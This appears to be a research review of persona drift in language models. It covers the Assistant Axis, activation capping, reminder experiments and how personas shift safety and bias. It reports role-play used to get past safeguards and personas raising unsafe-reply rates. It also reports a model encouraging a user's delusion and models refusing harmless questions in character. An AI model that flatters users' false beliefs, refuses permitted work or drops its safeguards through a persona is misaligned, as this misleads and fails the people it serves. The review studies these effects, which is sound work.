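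This is good evidence that diluted attention weakens a prompt's trace in small models, but it is less clear that dilution makes a chatbot break its instructions. Xiang told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer only in French, then had a simulated user ask in English for one chapter after another over eight turns. With a boost, 84% to 91% of conversations stayed in French throughout, compared with 78% without one. Chance could explain the difference, since there were only 32 conversations per condition. A constant boost did about as well as one that grew with the text, which is a little surprising if growing dilution is the main problem.

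The cone argument implies that a model's own writing does little to weaken the prompt, but in a preliminary run by Xiang, the trace faded at about the same rate whether a person or the model had written the text.

A persona can also persist through the text the model has already written. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier could still tell after 512 tokens which language the prompt had used, with 81% to 84% accuracy against 50% for guessing. It could no longer detect the prompt's details or genre. Each French sentence makes another more likely, even if the model's internal trace of the prompt is now faint. Similarly, a tutor playing Socrates might keep asking questions as long as its recent replies consist of questions. Once it has written an outline, the conversation contains an example of the opposite behavior.

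Training on user approval may also contribute to persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which still treats attention decay as a hypothesis, suggests that sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user, may make drift worse.

### Finding the assistant inside the model

Fading attention could explain why the model stops playing Socrates, but not why it then acts like a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for an internal representation of that assistant in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

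They began with a list of 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, ghost and hive. For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. An LLM judge removed the answers in which the model had not taken on the role. For the rest, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers that a layer passes on as it processes each token, and averaged them over all the tokens in the answers. The result is a role vector, a kind of average internal state for the model in that role. They made a default vector in the same way from answers given without a persona. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

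Assistant Axis = default vector − mean of the role vectors

The more a model's activations point along this axis, the more it resembles the default assistant. The axis largely matched the direction in which the roles differed most. Consultants, evaluators and reviewers were near the assistant's end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters near the other.

To check that the axis affects behavior, Lu and colleagues added or subtracted it while the models were answering. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. When they pushed it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

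The axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted it from post-trained models and applied it to two base models. Pushing the base models toward the assistant's end of the axis made them more likely to describe themselves as having supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant. This fits the role-play account, in which post-training selects and refines a character that the model could already play.

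The axis is a single direction, and Lu and colleagues expect it to miss some of the assistant's features. It may also work less well outside English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computes a similar assistant vector for several groups of languages. The cosine similarity between these vectors and the English one, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.92 for high-resource languages and 0.71 for low-resource ones, which have much less training text.

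### What moves a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues saw drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, but hardly any in coding and writing. They used three frontier models in turn to play the user, with 100 conversations on each subject, and all three models under test showed the same pattern whichever model played the user.

The user's latest message mattered most to where the model's next reply fell on the axis, although the word "drift" suggests a slow slide. From that message's content alone, Lu and colleagues could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant persona, while messages that disclosed emotional distress or demanded that the model describe its own experience moved it away. A therapy-like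 conversation may end far from the assistant persona mainly because the user's messages become more intimate.

One case study shows the same movement in Qwen when it was assigned the persona of an information broker. Questions about the character's background moved its activations further from the assistant's, while requests for explanations and practical advice moved them back, eventually into the assistant's normal range.

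### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to hold models in place. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and corrects the activations whenever they fall below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the minimum allowed position. If τ is 10 and the position is 4, the min term in the formula is −6, so the method adds 6v to raise the position to 10. If the position is 12, nothing changes. They set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their earlier recordings, close to the assistant's average, and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

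People sometimes use role-play to get around a model's safeguards, and Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 prompts of that kind. It cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But without the cap, the three models had given harmful replies to between 65% and 89% of such prompts, so after a cut of this size, about a quarter to a third of the prompts would still get harmful replies.

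Capping also helped when nobody was trying to misuse the model. In one simulated conversation, a user became convinced they had discovered a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen encouraged the belief. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same messages with capping on, it answered more cautiously and nudged the user toward healthier behavior.

For the company with the Socrates tutor, this cap would be counterproductive because it keeps the model close to the assistant. Lu and colleagues note that a small change to the formula sets a maximum instead, which might stop the tutor from becoming too much like the assistant. They did not test this on an assigned character, and it would probably not be enough, because the axis measures only how far the model is from the assistant. A model that has moved away could be playing a bard or a ghost instead of Socrates.

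### Losing an instruction and losing a default

Li and colleagues studied the loss of an instruction that exists only as text in the context window, while Lu and colleagues studied departures from a character that training has built into the model's parameters. The models in Lu and colleagues' drift experiments had no system prompt, so fading attention to one can't explain the drift. The Assistant Axis, however, doesn't explain why an agent picks up its partner's cheerfulness.

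Other experiments suggest that the length of a conversation matters less than its content. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters faded faster during tasks, and Ding and colleagues that a coding session usually changed the assistant's manner more than equally long filler. Ding and colleagues also tried compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary. This shortened the context but did not reliably restore the assistant's usual manner.

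Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, describes a personal agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that began to refer to Paul as somebody else. Software normally includes the system prompt in every call to the model, but a fault had made the software include the persona only on the first turn of a session, although the record of the conversation remained. Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault deliberately to test its effect. None of the 20 sessions with the persona present on every turn failed, compared with 37 of the 40 in which it was present only on the first turn. In some of these failures, for example, the agent treated Paul as a third party.

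Each session included between 1 and 15 automated check-ins before the test question. The number of check-ins did not affect the failure rate, so the persona did not fade gradually. The content of the conversation mattered more. When a human exchange rich in Paul's persona replaced the check-ins, the agent did not disown Paul in any of 20 sessions, even though the system prompt did not contain the persona. This resembles Xiang's finding that French can survive in the text.

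The change could also be hard to notice, because some of the failed agents began to chat normally again after the user objected. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 of them who was speaking, 17 identified themselves primarily as Claude. All 17 agents that still had the persona in their prompt answered as Paul.

This experiment shows that a model can have information about a persona from the conversation and still not speak as that persona. It is weaker evidence that training makes a model return to its default. The coding software's system prompt remained after Paul's was removed, and may have made the agent more likely to call itself Claude. The experiment also removed the persona prompt completely, whereas in an ordinary long conversation the prompt stays and its influence competes with that of everything after it.

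Some of that competition comes from the other speaker. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies settled into a style typical of that model. When two different models debated, they moved toward each other's styles, though not to the same degree. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. The study measured text rather than internal activity, but its results suggest that the copying Li and colleagues saw in LLaMA 2 also occurs in newer models, and that some models are more prone to it than others.

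It is also uncertain whether a persona keeps fading for as long as the conversation lasts. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. At each turn they measured the gap D between a model's predictions for the next token and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference. They then fitted a line to the change in the gap from one turn to the next:

ΔD = a + bD

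If b is negative, a large gap tends to shrink, and D settles around −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B this level was 20.4, and reminders of the goal lowered it to 17.6. The evidence is weak because the controlled task lasted only eight turns, and any noisy measurement that hovers around an average will give a negative b. Much of the gap may also reflect permanent differences between Llama and GPT-4.1 rather than drift.

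Drift would still level off if the persona were fading toward a fixed endpoint, the default assistant, because it would stop once the persona got there. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that sarcastic and cold personas in three commercial models moved closer to each model's own default style over 100 turns.

The evidence on the largest models so far comes from their behavior. Xiang's measurements stop at 1.5 billion parameters and those of Lu and colleagues at 70 billion, and neither study covers models trained to reason at length. None of these researchers measured both the prompt's share of attention and the model's position on the Assistant Axis in the same conversation. Measuring both while a student moves from discussing virtue to asking for an outline could show whether attention to the Socrates prompt falls before the assistant persona appears, or whether the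 request alone is enough to bring it out.

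## Experiments on personas in long conversations

The measurements inside models come mostly from short conversations. Experiments that record only behavior cover much longer interactions, including hundred-round interviews and coding sessions lasting hours, and some use recent commercial models. They can show how long a persona lasts and which remedies help, but not what happens inside the model.

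### Early conversations between chatbots

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of nine models, all tested without personas at first. Two copies of the same model answered in turn 36 questions about life, values and feelings that psychologists had used with pairs of people. Using personality questionnaires, Choi and colleagues found that the larger models changed more over the conversation. They then gave personas to two of the models that had drifted most, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 405B, but the personas did not clearly reduce the drift.

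The larger models may have drifted more because they had invented more personal history that could change. Two of the ten main topics in the small open models' answers were about being an AI, and a model that keeps describing itself as a program has little personal history to change. The medium and large models had no such topic among their top ten, and talked instead about their mothers, their regrets and their proudest achievements.

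### A hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo and colleagues replaced the second chatbot with one of two fixed scripts, each containing 102 user messages. In one script, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, its work or its favorite food. The other consisted of messages that real people had sent to chatbots, such as requests for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The eight characters included the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*.

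Generating a new long conversation for every test question would have cost too much, so the team cut each finished conversation at ten evenly spaced points and placed the text before each cut in front of each test question. A model playing Lestat, for example, answered the same question after no conversation, after about 11 rounds, and so on up to 102 rounds. An LLM judge also rated the replies within the conversations from 1 to 5 for knowledge, style and staying in character.

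In the task conversations, these ratings were significantly lower from round 7 on and never recovered. In the interviews, the drop became significant only in the last rounds. Since 102 rounds is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats, the early drop matters more to most users than the late one. Every conversation fit inside the context window, so missing text can't explain either drop.

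Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that tasks draw the model away from its persona, while interview questions keep it in the role. The difference remained when they compared conversations with the same number of tokens. Some of it may still come from the messages, because a request for a recipe gives a model playing a vampire less opportunity to show the persona than a question about the vampire's childhood. Answers to questions about the character's history and expertise got worse after both kinds of conversation, with no significant difference between them. Tasks may therefore suppress the persona temporarily more than they damage the model's ability to return to it.

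Personality interviews give some evidence against that reading. As conversations went on, the models' scores on five standard traits moved away from the character's known profile and toward that of the same model without a persona. The scores ended up closer to the no-persona profile after tasks. Vocabulary changed in the same direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the boastful hunter Gaston, began with words such as "magnificent", while the same model without a persona used phrases such as "As an AI". Over time, the character's typical words became rarer and the assistant's more common. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the two had fallen by 41%.

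One of the researchers checked the judge by rating 50 of the conversational replies. Their ratings matched exactly 64% of the time and were within one point of each other 94% of the time. The judge is therefore accurate enough to establish a downward trend over many replies, but not to grade a single reply.

### Effects on instructions and safety

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models with a persona were initially worse at following general instructions, such as converting a decimal number to binary, than the same models without one. The gap closed over the interviews as the persona faded. In the task conversations, quality rose and then fell, with or without a persona, possibly because the subject kept changing.

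On this point, the judge agreed with the human rater only 58% of the time when choosing the better of two answers, while guessing would give about 50%. IFBench gives firmer evidence because a program can score it. In most rounds, models with personas met its conditions, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions, less often than models without personas. Larger models stayed in character better and their performance dropped less when they had a persona, but the drop was still significant even in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

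To test safety, the team used XSTest, a set of 450 requests, some harmful and others that only look harmful, such as asking how to kill a Python script. At the start, models in character complied with more of the harmful requests than the default assistant did, and they also refused more of the harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they refused more of the harmful requests, until they were about as safe as the default assistant.

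Gemma 3 27B's responses show an advantage and a drawback of long conversations. When playing Lestat, the model at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but refused after 102 rounds of interview. When playing Mary Sibley, a scheming witch, it at first helped a user who wanted to stage a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds it refused this harmless request too.

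Refusals of harmless requests rose after interviews but fell after task conversations. Some refusals reflected the persona rather than caution. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, declined to give out Minnie Mouse's home address because she was not "some Disney character's personal assistant".

A method that kept a model in character as Lestat for a hundred rounds might also keep it answering harmful questions as readily as it did early in the conversation. An operator would therefore have to test both persona fidelity and safety.

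### Coding sessions and the default assistant

Ding and colleagues studied the default assistant rather than an assigned character. They copied a real coding session at 12 points, added an unrelated question to each copy, and discarded the copy once the model had answered, so the questions never affected the session itself. The session contained 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps by the coding agent. The drift gap compares the scores for these answers with the same model's scores after filler:

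drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the session

On five questions about coding, an LLM judge gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an average of 2.23 out of 3 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83. Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, scored 0.15 higher after the session than after filler. Neither a model's developer nor its use of extended reasoning predicted how far it would drift.

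A model with a low starting score can have a gap near zero because its score has little room to fall. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had a gap of −0.05 but scored only 0.88 after filler. Llama 3.3 70B had a similar gap of −0.03 but scored above 2.6 both times, which is much better evidence of stability.

The session came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so a model such as GPT-4o was continuing a conversation that Claude had written. Some of the measured drift may be the model imitating Claude's manner. A larger test with 57 sessions fits this explanation, since Claude Code sessions caused roughly twice as much drift in the same model as sessions from Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent. Shuffled and unrelated sessions changed the replies about as much as the real history did, which suggests that the specific history mattered little.

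The larger test also measured how little compaction did to reset drift. Across 169 compactions, the drift gap changed by an average of only −0.03, well within the 0.08 margin that the team had set in advance for changes too small to matter.

The measured size of the drift depends on the judge. Ding and colleagues used judges from five model families, which disagreed even on whether average drift in the larger test was positive or negative but agreed on which models drifted more. Newer models differ widely. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

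Ding and colleagues asked models for a single command with no introduction or formatting. After the session, the four Claude models in the original comparison committed most of the breaches. Several other models followed the rule but wrote much longer answers than they did after filler. Newer models mostly obeyed strict format rules.

### A persona lost in one step

Fraile Navarro investigated why a personal agent named Paul had begun to treat Paul as somebody else. Once the software stopped sending the persona, a single automated check-in was enough to produce the failure, and all ten sessions failed. When the persona stayed in the system prompt, none of 46 tests produced the failure, including an exact replay of the original conversation. These results count against Fraile Navarro's first suspicion, that the software's automated check-ins had gradually displaced the persona.

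Restoring the prompt worked just as quickly. It repaired all ten sessions in one test, and in five more it got the agent to speak as Paul again instead of about him. Arguing with the agent was less effective. When the user objected that the two of them were plainly talking to each other, only 13 of 37 affected sessions returned to normal conversation.

An operator who searched the transcripts for obvious slips would have missed some of the failures. When the user's greeting did not mention Paul by name, none of ten agents without the persona prompt spoke of Paul as another person, but all ten said they were Claude when asked who they were.

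These results come from one model, Claude Opus 4.5, in one piece of coding software. A programming fault is not drift in the usual sense, but the two can look alike to a user. Before blaming the length of the conversation for the Socrates tutor's lapses, the company should check that its software still sends the persona with every message.

### Copying between models

The other speaker can also change how a model behaves. In the debates that Ko and Geiping ran, they converted each reply into a vector and measured how far a model moved toward its partner:

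pull on A = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

Here a and b are the vectors of the last replies from models A and B when each debates a copy of itself, and m is the vector of A's last reply when it debates B. A value of 0 means A has not moved toward B's usual endpoint, and 1 means it has moved the whole distance in that direction. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. On average, two different models ended a debate about 24% closer together than their endpoints from debating copies of themselves.

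Each debater also had an assigned side, which is a very minimal persona. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral positions whichever side they were given, and a GPT model told to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout, but it also leaned toward support when it had no assigned side, so it may have been following its default rather than its instructions.

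The software that connects two models may cause some of this copying. A chat model normally sees its own lines labeled "assistant" and the other speaker's labeled "user", so when two models talk, each line needs a different label depending on which model is reading it. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) stored each line with its true speaker and relabeled the whole history as "self" and "partner" before each reply. They tested this on conversations between a client with a problem and a model responding to them.

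With the ordinary history, human annotators found that a speaker had taken over its partner's role in 82% of conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. With the relabeled history, they found no such cases in any of the nine model pairings. Relabeling also kept the clients' descriptions of their worries, emotions and motives closer to their original answers in eight of nine comparisons, though most of these improvements were modest.

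When one chatbot plays the user in an experiment, some of the drift may come from confusion about who said what, which is less likely when a person is typing. LLM judges can also be wrong. One still reported role-swapping in 3% to 24% of the relabeled conversations, where people found none.

### Reminders and targeted corrections

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports a trial, with 1,200 conversations, of whether repeating a persona keeps it from fading as a conversation goes on. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The prompt described symptoms such as losing focus and interrupting people, at high or moderate intensity. DeepSeek played the friend.

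Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, all four models rated the latest stretch for 18 ADHD symptoms on a scale from 0 to 3. The team added up the average ratings to get a score out of 54. Without any remedy, this score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, and by the end the student's replies showed little sign of ADHD.

The team tried three kinds of message. The first repeated the whole persona, and the second was a two-sentence reminder to follow it. For the third, a separate model compared the latest ratings with those from the first four turns and wrote a short correction, such as an instruction to show more restlessness. The software showed each message to the student model for one reply and then removed it.

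The full persona and the reminder came either on a fixed schedule (after turns 8, 16 and 24) or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. The corrections came only when the score had moved that far. The last column of the table shows how much each remedy slowed the decline after turn 8, the earliest it could take effect.

| Remedy | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
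|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

No remedy stopped the drift. Even the specific corrections left the score well below its starting value, partly because it had already fallen steeply before the first message.

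Intervening only when a detector found drift worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. Detection triggers an intervention only after the persona has slipped, while a scheduled intervention can come earlier. The detector also saved no effort, typically triggering four repetitions of the persona or five reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. A higher threshold might make detection more selective, but the trial did not test one.

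The messages also seem to lose their effect quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score barely changed between ratings with a message in between, but fell by about five points between ratings without one. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the stretches without a message include the steep fall at the start. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if each message mainly improved the next reply.

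The 87% figure needs the most caution. The team based the corrections on the same 18 ratings it used to measure success, so the student model may have learned to score well on the scale without becoming a more convincing student. The corrections also used the recent conversation and came from an additional model, and the trial can't separate these influences. Finally, the corrections aimed to restore the student's behavior from the first four turns, so they would have preserved any caricature of ADHD in those turns.

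The trial also used only one kind of persona, in one setting. A list of symptoms is unusually easy to rate and correct item by item. A real student might mention lost homework once and then move on, so a drop in visible symptoms is not always a failure to stay in character. A comparable correction for the Socrates tutor might be to have it ask a question before explaining anything, which would be easier to check than whether it was using irony.

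### Retraining and memory

Developers can train a model to be consistent instead of correcting it during the conversation. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this with models that play a therapy patient, a student or a chat partner. They wanted to prevent failures such as a depressed patient who becomes cheerful after a single exchange.

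They used an LLM judge, J, which returns 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 if they are not. One measure compares each of the T replies with the persona prompt P:

prompt consistency = (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ)

Another compares each reply with every earlier one and keeps the lowest result, so a single contradiction is enough to fail that reply:

line consistency = (1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ), for all i < t

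If a patient gives ten replies and the last contradicts the third, line consistency is 8/9. For a third measure, the judge answers questions about the persona based on the conversation so far. This can detect when a patient with social anxiety starts to sound enthusiastic about large parties, even without directly contradicting an earlier statement.

During training, the model held whole conversations. The judge scored each reply on one of these measures, and an algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Abdulhai and colleagues report that this cut inconsistency by more than 55%. For example, a simulated patient that used to give 20 inconsistent replies in 100 would now give fewer than nine.

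The team checked its measures against human ratings, but the final score came from the same kind of judge that had provided the reward. Rewarding consistency also carries a risk, because a judge that compares every reply with the opening description may penalize believable change. A patient who never feels any better is as unrealistic as one who is cured in a single exchange. This matters less for a Socrates tutor, since nobody expects his character to develop.

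The 55% and the 87% for specific corrections aren't directly comparable, because one measures inconsistent replies and the other measures how fast a symptom score falls. The choice between the methods will often depend on access. Training, split-softmax and activation capping all require control over the model's parameters or internal activity, while a company that rents a model through an online service can usually only add text.

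Memory systems also add text, but they select it to fit the current situation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes FictionRAG (2026), which divides a character's knowledge among separate stores and uses detected failures to correct what it retrieves. According to the same source, this substantially improved stability in long stories. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for their own experiment, which is to keep the persona description but retrieve only the parts of the earlier conversation relevant to the current request.

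Retrieving only the relevant parts of the conversation might help a model playing a tutor after an hour of essay questions, because it would no longer see dozens of replies in the assistant's manner. But if the student asks for another outline, the most relevant passage may be the last outline the tutor wrote, which would give the model a fresh example of the wrong behavior. Fraile Navarro found that a recent exchange strongly in character could keep the model playing Paul even without the system prompt, so it may be better to retrieve replies that are both relevant and in character.

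### Where the experiments disagree

Choi and colleagues found more drift in larger models, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues found less, but the two teams measured different abilities. Choi's team observed models that had no assigned persona and made one up during the conversation. Luz de Araujo's team asked models to keep to a character they had been given. Larger models may be better at both inventing a persona and following a description of one. The second experiment is the better guide for a company that assigns its own persona.

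Reminders seem much more effective in some experiments than in others. A short reminder restored the assistant's usual manner almost completely in Ding and colleagues' tests, and the full prompt brought Paul back every time, but in the ADHD trial a similar remedy slowed the decline by a fifth to two-fifths. In the first two experiments, the reminder or prompt was still in the context window when the model answered, and Ding and colleagues detected no weakening of their reminder's effect over the stretches they tested. In the ADHD trial, the software removed each message after one reply. The persona being restored also matters, because a model is probably easier to return to the default assistant than to a distracted student.

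The wording of the reminder may also have helped. Ding and colleagues told the models that they had no aesthetic preferences, then asked them questions that included their favorite programming language. When a model's output denies a favorite, it may simply repeat the reminder.

Drift also developed differently across the experiments. Characters faded over many rounds in the interviews, the student's symptoms fell fastest at the start, and the change after coding sessions was present at the earliest measurement. The simulated users account for some of these differences. The task script that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used never responded to what the character said. It might ask for a cookie recipe and then whether heaven is real, and such abrupt changes of topic give the model little material for developing a persona. The simulated friend in the ADHD trial did respond, but only with questions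 about school, and never mentioned the student's condition. People who seek out a character may talk to it as that character, which would help to sustain the persona.

Other differences come from the LLM judges. The four judges in the ADHD trial agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1 for their average score, while the judges of coding sessions disagreed on the direction of the average change. Recognizing a described symptom is easier than deciding how "assistant-like" a reply sounds. But judges can agree and still be wrong, and the ADHD trial had no human raters.

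Researchers also tend to choose personas that are very different from the default assistant and so have more room to drift. The ADHD trial left out students with mild or no symptoms because earlier work had found little drift in them. Lestat and Gaston are very unlike a polite assistant. A courteous librarian would probably drift less, and any drift would be harder to notice. Socrates seems closer to the assistant because he is civil and likes to discuss ideas, but he withholds the answers that students will press him to give.

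## Experiments on how a persona changes a model's safety and judgment

In the hundred-round experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models that had just taken on a character complied with more harmful requests than the default assistant. Besides changing how a model talks, a persona can change which requests it refuses, how well it reasons and how it judges what it reads. Two studies from 2023 measured these side effects on models that are now long out of date.

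### ChatGPT as "a bad person"

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, gave the model behind ChatGPT 90 personas through its system prompt. Most were public figures such as politicians, dictators and athletes, and a few were descriptions such as "a good person". In the main test, the team asked each persona to say something bad about subjects such as countries, religions and professions. An automated tool, Perspective API, scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 1.

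Without a persona, the model's average toxicity score was 0.11, and it answered only 13% of requests for something toxic. As "a bad person", it scored 0.62 and answered 96% of them. Dictator personas averaged 0.40, journalists 0.29 and businesspeople 0.15.

The team counted only the most toxic of five replies to each request, so the scores are higher than a typical reply would have received. A model that says something bad while playing a bad person is also doing what the prompt asked. The results for real people are harder to dismiss, because the persona prompt gave only a name and the model supplied the abusive manner. The model was about three times as toxic when playing Muhammad Ali as it was with no persona.

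### Identities that lowered exam scores

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 identities, such as "a religious person" or "a lifelong Republican", and tested the models on 24 sets of questions in subjects including mathematics, law and medicine. They averaged each score over three wordings of the persona prompt, with three runs per wording.

ChatGPT-3.5 scored significantly lower under 80% of the identities than it did as "a human", though a drop on just one of the 24 question sets was enough to count. The result for disability is much stronger. When playing a physically disabled person, the model did worse than when playing an able-bodied person on 23 of the 24 sets, and its average score was 33% lower. When asked directly, it denied that disability affects mathematical ability.

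When the model played a disabled person, 58% of its errors were refusals to answer that cited a supposed limitation. The rest were reasoning mistakes with no sign of a stereotype in the text, so a user would have had no reason to suspect that the persona caused them. Instructions to avoid stereotypes barely helped. GPT-4-Turbo was the least affected of the four models, but it still did worse under 42% of the identities.

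One of the three prompts told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which encouraged it to guess what those abilities were. This may explain why the identities affected answers to chemistry questions at all. The model's chemistry score fell by 69% when it played a religious person, and the prompt's wording doesn't justify guessing that a religious person is bad at chemistry.

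### Harmful requests to newer models

Newer models are generally less toxic. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports low toxicity scores for most of them on the same Perspective API, even in response to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. But it did not test the models with personas, so a persona might still raise the scores.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested how personas affect models' responses to harmful requests. They wrote 25 short personality descriptions, most with extreme traits, and put each in the system prompt of four open models. They sent the models about 380 safety-test prompts. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies 3.3% of the time without a persona and 17% of the time, on average, with one. With personas, the average was 32% for Gemma 3 27B, and two Qwen3.5 models fell between it and Llama. In a smaller test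 with ten of the personas, two models that reason at length before answering did no better, giving unsafe replies 22% and 23% of the time.

Sample dialogues made some models much safer. Adding five harmless exchanges in the persona's style lowered Gemma's rate to 3% and Llama's to 6%, though both Qwen models stayed at about 23%. Harmless exchanges without a persona also lowered Llama's rate slightly, so some of the benefit probably comes from the examples rather than from a better description of the character.

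Personas therefore still affect safety in models newer than those of 2023, at least in open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tests used single requests to exaggerated personalities and did not include the strongest commercial models of 2026.

Commercial models can still take on an unpleasant character's values. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 filled in a standard moral questionnaire as eight toxic characters, and their answers consistently gave little weight to care and fairness. This shows that the models played the characters well, but it is weak evidence of whether they would help a user do harm while in character.

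### Reasoning and judgment in newer models

Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested three models with 23 demographic and professional personas on tasks such as querying a database, shopping online and playing a card game. DeepSeek-V3's card-game score fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when the prompt said it was from Africa. A white persona raised its score from 71.2 to 77.0 but cut Qwen3-235B's from 61.7 to 37.9. Results on database and operating-system tasks usually changed by five points or less.

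Some of this effect may have nothing to do with identity. The persona was assigned in a short exchange before the task that the baseline lacked. Every racial and regional persona lowered the card-game scores of both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, as one would expect if the extra text itself caused part of the drop. Gupta and colleagues had guarded against this by using "a human" as their baseline.

The measured effect of a persona also depends on the format of the prompt. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, a different paper from the safety study of the same title, put about 5,000 multiple-choice questions to five small open models under 41 personas. They repeated the test in 48 versions that varied the wording of the persona, the format of the question and the randomness of the output. The best and worst personas changed from version to version. Even with the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B,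 a persona that got a question right in one version got it right in all 48 only 47% of the time. A ranking of identities from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of a particular prejudice. The gap that Gupta and colleagues found for disability is much harder to attribute to such variation, because it appeared on nearly every subject and across three wordings.

Personas may affect larger models less. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026), persona effects on reasoning tests in the Qwen2.5 family peaked at 7 billion parameters and were close to noise at 14 billion. The card-game results for the far larger Qwen3-235B suggest that greater size doesn't prevent persona effects on every kind of task.

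People also assign personas to try to get better answers. In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that telling a model it is a world-class expert does not reliably make it more accurate on difficult academic questions, and that telling it that it is a layperson or a toddler often makes it less accurate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert personas improved some kinds of writing and extraction but lowered scores on coding and factual multiple-choice questions.

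An agent playing a toddler should fail a graduate physics question, and a correct answer would be a character hallucination. Demographic personas are different because being religious or disabled doesn't imply failing such a question, so the same drop in accuracy would be bias. Evaluators therefore have to decide what a persona ought to know before they can use a benchmark score to distinguish faithful role-play from bias.

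A persona can greatly affect a model's performance on tasks that call for an opinion. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared one model's labels under 1,500 personas with human labels. On a task about sensitive content, a combined accuracy score (on a scale of 0 to 1) ranged from 0.416 for the worst persona to 0.792 for the best. Some gap is expected between the extremes of 1,500 attempts, but this one is wide for a company that uses a persona to moderate posts. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that partisan personas made models more polarized in which political messages they endorsed. Such an agent's endorsement partly reflects its prompt, so researchers shouldn't read it as a stable political attitude.

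### Training a model to be Freddy Krueger

Fine-tuning a model to play a character can weaken its training to refuse harmful requests. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each on the dialogue of one character from RoleBench. On a standard set of 520 harmful requests, the original model refused 98.5%, while the copies refused 74.8% on average.

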